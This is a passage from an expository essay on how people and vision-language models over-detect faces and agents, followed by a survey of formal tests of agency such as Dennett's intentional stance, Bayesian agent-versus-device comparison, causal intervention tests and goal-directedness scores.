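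Sharma and colleagues also modelled the macaque cells with a neural network trained to classify objects. They fitted the network's features to the cells' responses, using only pictures without real or illusory faces. The fitted model predicted how strongly each site preferred illusory faces, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions. Much of the preference may therefore come from a general sensitivity to shapes that faces share with other objects, such as round dark holes.

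### Models that learn from pictures and text

Vision-language models learn from pictures and text together, and can answer questions about pictures. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed several of these models illusory faces from the collection by Hamilton and colleagues. Each model had to classify each picture as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other, where "human" meant "a human face". They used 400 faces that people had not read as human, and three controls for each: another part of the same photograph, the face cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a patch of its average colour. The table shows how often each model answered "human".

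| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP, larger version | 44% | 51% | 87% | 87% |
| ViT (pictures only) | 5% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

Only LLaVA-1.5 responded to the face, although without the controls it and Qwen2-VL would seem to have the same illusion. Qwen2-VL gave the same answer to every patch of plain colour, and when the researchers asked it to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person each time. It also answered "human" when they gave it no picture, so its answer came entirely from its prior expectation. People looking for walking dots, by contrast, became more inclined to say no as the evidence got worse.

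The wording of the question mattered as much as it did when Piaget asked children about the sun. LLaVA-1.5 classified 11 per cent of the illusory faces as human when the question only named the five categories. When the question mentioned a possible face-like pattern and extended "human" to include such patterns, the figure rose to 96 per cent, and the model also classified every plain patch as human.

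Chen and colleagues suggest that the models confuse "face" with "human face" because most faces in captioned pictures belong to people. The models tested were small, freely available and well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Their error rates may not apply to those systems, but tests of those systems also need controls.

Researchers have also begun to test frontier models on moving shapes. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) adapts the Frith–Happé animations, in which triangles move much as they do in Heider and Simmel's 1944 film. It scores both how much intention a model attributes to the triangles and how appropriate the attribution is. The distinction is useful because a model could attribute many intentions to the triangles and be wrong about all of them. Like Heider and Simmel's film, animations with a plot cannot reveal false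 alarms. A model may also have been trained on descriptions of such films, and so have learned that the expected answer is a story.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) presents a more specialised model, SIMPLE, that connects the perception of social behaviour with an understanding of physics. This could help it avoid mistaking a shape for an agent when the shape changes course in a collision.

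### Inherited human categories

The networks show that a system can make human-like mistakes about faces without having evolved under threat from predators, but people may make those mistakes for a different reason. Natural selection could have given humans a broad face detector because missing a face was dangerous, even though ordinary training produced a similar one in a machine.

The networks are also not independent of people. Hamilton and colleagues found their photographs by searching the web for phrases such as "faces in things", so somebody had usually noticed the face already, and their detectors scored well by agreeing with a person about where it was. People also chose the object categories that networks learn and wrote the captions for the pictures. If a network trained this way divides the world as people do, it may have learned that division from them.

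Copying is less likely to explain why the five networks of Gupta and Dobs differed, because they all learned from the same collection of pictures or parts of it. Chen and colleagues also cite research that found units selective for faces in untrained networks. Some of the tendency may therefore come from a network's structure, before it has learned any human category.

Chicks hatched in the dark have not learned from human labels, but their ancestors faced predators. Comparisons with animals therefore rule out human teaching but leave survival as a possible explanation, whereas in most comparisons with neural networks only human teaching remains possible. A system shaped by neither would be more informative. Researchers could train a network to predict what happens next in unlabelled video from cameras left running in forests, streets and ponds, then examine whether it represents animals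 differently from falling rocks and blowing leaves. To judge whether the network distinguished agents more accurately than people do, they would need a test of agency that did not rely on people's opinions about what is an agent.

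## Formal tests of what counts as an agent

Showing that a person has over-detected an agent requires a standard for what an agent is. Any reasonable standard counts a leopard rustling the grass as an agent and the wind as something else, but the choice of standard matters a great deal for thermostats, slime moulds and computer programs. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests that ignore what a thing looks like. Most depend either on whether attributing a goal to the thing helps an observer predict its behaviour, or on whether the thing would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

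### Prediction and real patterns

The best-known standard comes from Dennett, who distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer can predict from its physical makeup and the laws of physics (the physical stance), from the assumption that it will work as designed (the design stance), or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and will act rationally given them (the intentional stance). People take the intentional stance towards each other all the time. *Real Patterns* (1991) gives the example of someone throwing a brick at a man. Anyone can predict that the man will duck, but nobody could do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals through his nerves. On this view, a thing is an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better than the other stances do, or about as well with far less work.

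Dennett argues that agency can be a real pattern rather than a mere convenience for the observer. On his account, a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every point. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, mostly in alternating groups of ten, with some dots changed at random. A full list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only nine dots break the rule, and specifying the position of each takes 10 bits, then the rule and 90 bits of exceptions can replace the list. With enough random changes, the rule and its exceptions take at least as many bits as the full list, and the pattern is gone. A pattern can be real even if nobody has found the shorter description, so people can overlook an agent that is there, and they can also be wrong when they think they see one.

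Dennett uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a pattern of trillions of cells could work as a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rule, but this would take an enormous amount of calculation. Another observer, who realised that the pattern was playing chess, could predict the next move by working out what would be good for white. This method is much faster but riskier, since the program might play badly. Both observers can see all the cells and the rule, so the chess player is not an extra physical thing that the first observer has missed.

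More than one pattern can be real at once. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. Both can get rich, and neither has to be wrong. Dennett also borrows a comparison from the philosopher William Wimsatt: a bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater needs only the average for an area full of ants. People who disagree about whether an ant colony is one agent or thousands may be in the same position as the bird and the anteater.

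Dennett's standard does not specify how much attributing a goal to a thing must improve prediction before the thing counts as an agent. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests attributing a goal when it unites facts that a mechanical explanation would leave separate. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and probably no single chemical mechanism covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. A thermostat closes a switch when the room is cold, and one mechanism explains every case, so attributing a desire for warmth adds nothing to the explanation.

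### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually takes the best available action to reach that goal. They then use Bayes' rule to find the probability that a thing is an agent, based on how well each kind of description predicts its behaviour.

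Suppose a dot can step either towards a lamp or away from it, and nine of its ten steps go towards the lamp. An agent that wants to reach the lamp steps towards it with probability 0.9. A device that works like a coin flip does so with probability 0.5. The probabilities of this exact sequence of steps are

agent: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387

coin flip: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The evidence favours the agent over the device by about 40 to 1. But if the observer thinks such dots are devices 100 times as often as agents, the device is still about 2.5 times as likely. Each further step towards the lamp multiplies the odds on the agent by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so two more would make the agent slightly more likely than the device.

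A coin flip is a weak alternative to the agent model. Suppose the dot is a speck of dust, and a model of the wind gave each of the ten observed steps a probability of 0.95, including the step away from the lamp. The whole sequence then has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is about 15 times its probability under the agent model. An observer who measured the gusts can use this figure, but one who only supposes afterwards that the wind blew that way has to average over all 1,024 possible sequences of gusts. That average gives each step a probability of 0.5, the same as a coin flip. An observer who knows little about the wind can therefore have good reason to favour an agent that a better-informed observer would reject. This supports Hume's view that people imagine agents because they do not know the real causes.

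Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moved around a simulated grid containing four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one balloon or another. The table shows the odds implied by their results, starting from even odds.

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
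| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another, if agents keep one goal | Device | About 1 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if agents can change goals | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and the triangle had to make many more good moves to get there. The last two rows describe the same path, and whether it looks like the work of an agent depends entirely on whether the observer assumes that agents can change their minds. That assumption is partly a matter of fact. People do change their minds, so an observer who allows for it has the better model of people.

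The method also has a theoretical difficulty, because a device description can be any rule, including "work out the best way to reach the balloon and do that", which is really an agent description. If observers can use any computer program as a description and penalise programs only for length, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to that penalty. The agent description's advantage then stays within a fixed limit, however much evidence accumulates. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But planning takes time, and this penalty doesn't count the planning in an agent description, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They propose offsetting this with an extra penalty on complicated goals. How borderline cases are classified will depend on the size chosen for that penalty.

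### Changing what an action does

An agent and a wind of the right strength and direction could produce the same ten steps, so watching the dot may never distinguish them. Moving the lamp would, because only an agent would change course in response. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

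Their example is the mouse on the ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It reaches the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter can now change these numbers and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should start choosing left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice usually carries the mouse to the side it did not choose, it should also start choosing left. That second change is the more revealing one. An animal that always headed towards the smell of cheese would follow the cheese to a new place, but it would go on choosing right on the reversed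 ice.

Kenton and colleagues add a check for responses that have no purpose. If the mouse landed on a random square whatever it chose, an agent in its place would have no reason to adjust its choice to the position of the cheese. A compass needle, by contrast, turns towards a magnet whether or not turning achieves anything. A similar check distinguishes a goal from a means. If the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese, it should stop adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it still adjusts, it probably cares about its position for its own sake.

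This test corrects a weakness in the method of Orseau and colleagues. Their method is based only on what a thing actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

The proof that the causal test finds all agents and nothing else assumes that agents always choose the best option, but a real mouse might keep heading for the cheese out of habit after its choices had stopped mattering. The test also requires experiments that nobody can perform on a storm or a river. Finally, the thing being tested must have a chance to find out about the change, so it may fail because it is not an agent or because it did not notice.

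The result can also depend on whether the investigator includes whatever made the thing. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. The cardboard triangle in Heider and Simmel's film also fails the test alone but passes together with the psychologists who moved it. Viewers who took the triangle for a pursuer were mistaken in treating it as an agent without the psychologists.

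### Degrees of goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score. For a given goal, they imagine agents at every level of competence, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows. They find the one that best predicts the observed behaviour, and the score is the amount by which it predicts better than pure chance. If a mouse has two options and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is

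0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 (about 0.69), and one that moves at random scores zero. The score is also zero for any goal the mouse's actions cannot affect.

These numbers measure evidence and can be converted into odds like those for the dot and the lamp. The dot went towards the lamp 90 per cent of the time, which gives a score of about 0.37 per step, or 3.68 for all ten steps. Raising *e* to the power of 3.68 gives odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of an agent over a coin flip.

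MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness in a small simulated world with a cliff. Even a perfect performer's score fell when they enlarged the area that counted as success, because reaching a goal is weak evidence of aiming for it if many ways of behaving lead there. When the goal is unknown, the researchers score the behaviour against a range of possible goals and keep the highest score. That score stayed high in the same experiment because the performer always headed for the nearest part of the area, and so seemed to be aiming for that part.

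The measure's main weakness is that it compares goals only with chance. A thermostat that switches the heater on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm gets the highest possible score for keeping the room comfortable. It keeps that score after someone rewires the heater, because the measure treats consistent failure as no more likely to be chance than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such failures. The rock in the pipe can also get the full 0.69 if the model treats its size as a choice between two options, although that score amounts to odds of only 2 to 1. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour so far.

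The score also depends on what the observer measures. Anything that behaves predictably gets the highest score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so the observer has to leave the thing's own movements out of the list of possible goals. If the observer doesn't measure the thing's real goal, the score may be misleadingly low.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. These cases show that behaviour sometimes provides no evidence about goals, but the mouse may still have a goal, and an experimenter could test for one by putting the cheese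 back.

Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might or might not accept cheese that it can only eat later. An observer can distinguish some of these possibilities by offering the mouse alternatives, but there are always more to try, so it is hard to know exactly what the mouse wants. This matters less for deciding whether the mouse is an agent, since it would be one on any of these interpretations.

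### Reference frames

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to every part of the concept. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that an observer has to make a separate choice to settle each of these:

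- **Boundary.** When a person uses a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Whether a movement starts inside the thing or outside it depends on which causes the observer includes.
- **Goal.** An observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees, or a rock as wanting to roll downhill, so some principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
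- **Adaptation.** A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call the four choices, taken together, a reference frame, and conclude that whether something is an agent depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

Abel and colleagues are right that these choices are unavoidable, but calling them "arbitrary" is too strong. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and once we choose the platform as the frame, the speed is a matter of fact. Some frames for agency are also much more useful than others. Nobody can predict anything about a rock by assuming that it wants to convince observers it is a rock. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames, but they leave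 the question open.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, show how a definition can exclude empty goals. If observers may attribute any goal, everything is an agent, because anything indifferent to every outcome behaves perfectly whatever it does. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something whose way of behaving also differs between at least two situations, which would exclude the rock in the pipe.

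*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues against letting an observer decide where an agent's boundary lies. If an outside agent has to separate a system from its surroundings, something else has to do the same for that agent, and so on without end. The paper proposes instead that a real agent determines its own boundary. The objection works against the view that observers create agency by drawing boundaries. It is weaker if observers only choose which question to ask, because a mouse will respond to reversed ice the same way whoever is studying it.

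### A storm, a thermostat, a slime mould and a person

Nobody has applied all these tests to the same set of things, so most entries in the following table are inferences from the definitions.

| | Does a goal help prediction? | Agent or device? | Causal test | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | No | Device | Fails | Near zero for goals such as punishing a village |
| Thermostat | Barely | About even | Fails alone, passes with its designers | Highest possible |
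| Slime mould | Somewhat | Uncertain | Partly passes | Probably high for reaching food |
| Person | Enormously | Agent | Passes | High for many goals |

A storm is not an agent by any of these tests, so calling one angry, and meaning it literally, is over-detection. Physics predicts a storm's path better than any wish attributed to it, and the storm would presumably take the same path if the village in its way were empty. Storms do respond to their surroundings, as when a hurricane weakens over land, but they do so whatever the consequences. The belief that storms punish wrongdoing could be tested by making a prediction and comparing it with the records. If storms hit innocent and guilty villages equally often, the score for that goal is zero.

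Formal tests differ in how they treat a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues call it a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is too low" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret anything that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. This does not settle whether a thermostat is an agent, because the beliefs may be trivial and the observer supplies the interpretation. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes asking whether a thing's workings are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal. A thermostat could easily meet this standard, because it does so little that could conflict with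 the interpretation.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) sets a stricter minimum. An agent must transform the information it receives so that the original can't be recovered, and the way it does this must be able to change over time. An ordinary thermostat would fail because its rule never changes. The thermostat and a homing missile still meet the broad definition of an agent, but the missile would fail the causal test too, because it would steer away from its target if someone wired its fins backwards.

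The slime mould does better than the thermostat. It rebuilds its network when researchers alter the maze and so change where each direction of growth leads. It also fits Bennett's condition fairly well, since the rule about tubes and flow explains how it finds short routes but not how it weighs richer food against bright light. The thickness of its tubes depends on past flow, so its response to a signal can change with experience. But nobody seems to have run an equivalent of the reversed-ice test. Researchers could build a chamber in which growing towards the smell of food moved the food away and growing in another direction brought it closer. The slime mould would pass if it learned to grow in that other direction. If it kept following the smell, it would resemble the thermostat, except that natural selection, rather than designers, would have produced its response.

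A person passes these tests easily. Drivers who are told that someone has reversed the steering will, after some practice, turn the wheel the other way. But a reflex would fail, because a knee kicks when a doctor taps it, whatever the kick achieves. The tests apply to a particular piece of behaviour and a particular goal, so a person can count as an agent even if their knee does not.

### One boundary or several

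Where an accurate learner would draw the line between agents and non-agents depends partly on how much it can calculate. In the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited time could predict every cell of a chess-playing pattern without mentioning chess. A learner with unlimited memory and computation might likewise predict a leopard atom by atom. Dennett would say that the leopard's goals were still a real pattern, but this learner would gain nothing by using it. All real learners have limited memory and computation, so the category of agents is useful to them. They will differ in how many errors they accept in exchange for less work, as Jones and Brown do.

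There is still some reason to expect agreement. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that separate human groups have all formed a concept of something like water, because water's properties occur together everywhere. It also warns against treating concepts as simply "out there" with fixed boundaries. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a concept learned by one Bayesian learner is guaranteed to translate into the concepts of another. Roughly, the concept must account for everything that separate parts of the evidence have in common, and an observer must be able to work it out from only some of those parts.

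An animal's search for food comes close to meeting these conditions. Two observers, one watching a mouse only in the morning and the other only in the afternoon, could each discover that it seeks cheese, and this goal explains much of what its morning and afternoon behaviour have in common. A storm's supposed anger does not meet the conditions, because air pressure and temperature already account for what the different parts of the storm share. The comparison is an illustration rather than a proof, since a mouse's hunger and habits also connect its behaviour at the two times.

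The theorem guarantees translation only where the conditions at least approximately hold. Different models can make identical predictions using very different internal concepts, a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. *Natural Latents* cites a good deal of evidence that people and AI systems form similar concepts anyway, although many of those systems learned from human language and labels.

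Accurate learners would therefore probably agree on several narrower categories and might not need a single boundary. The broadest category would contain everything that corrects its course towards a target, including thermostats and missiles. A smaller one would contain things that change their methods when the effects of their actions change, such as mice. The smallest would contain things that consider what others believe and want. Someone repairing a heating system needs only the broadest category, but a trapper has to know that a mouse may learn to avoid the trap, and a negotiator has to know that the other side is working out what the negotiator wants. Two learners could agree about all three categories and still use the word "agent" for different ones.

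The same applies to where one agent ends and another begins. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a type of learning program made up of an actor and a critic. The actor chooses whatever the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither aims for the reward, but together they behave as if they did. The program can be correctly described as either two agents or one, because the simpler description preserves the causes and effects that matter at its own level. An ant colony may be similar. A learner predicting both where a single ant will walk and where the colony will move its nest would do well to treat both the ant and the colony as agents.
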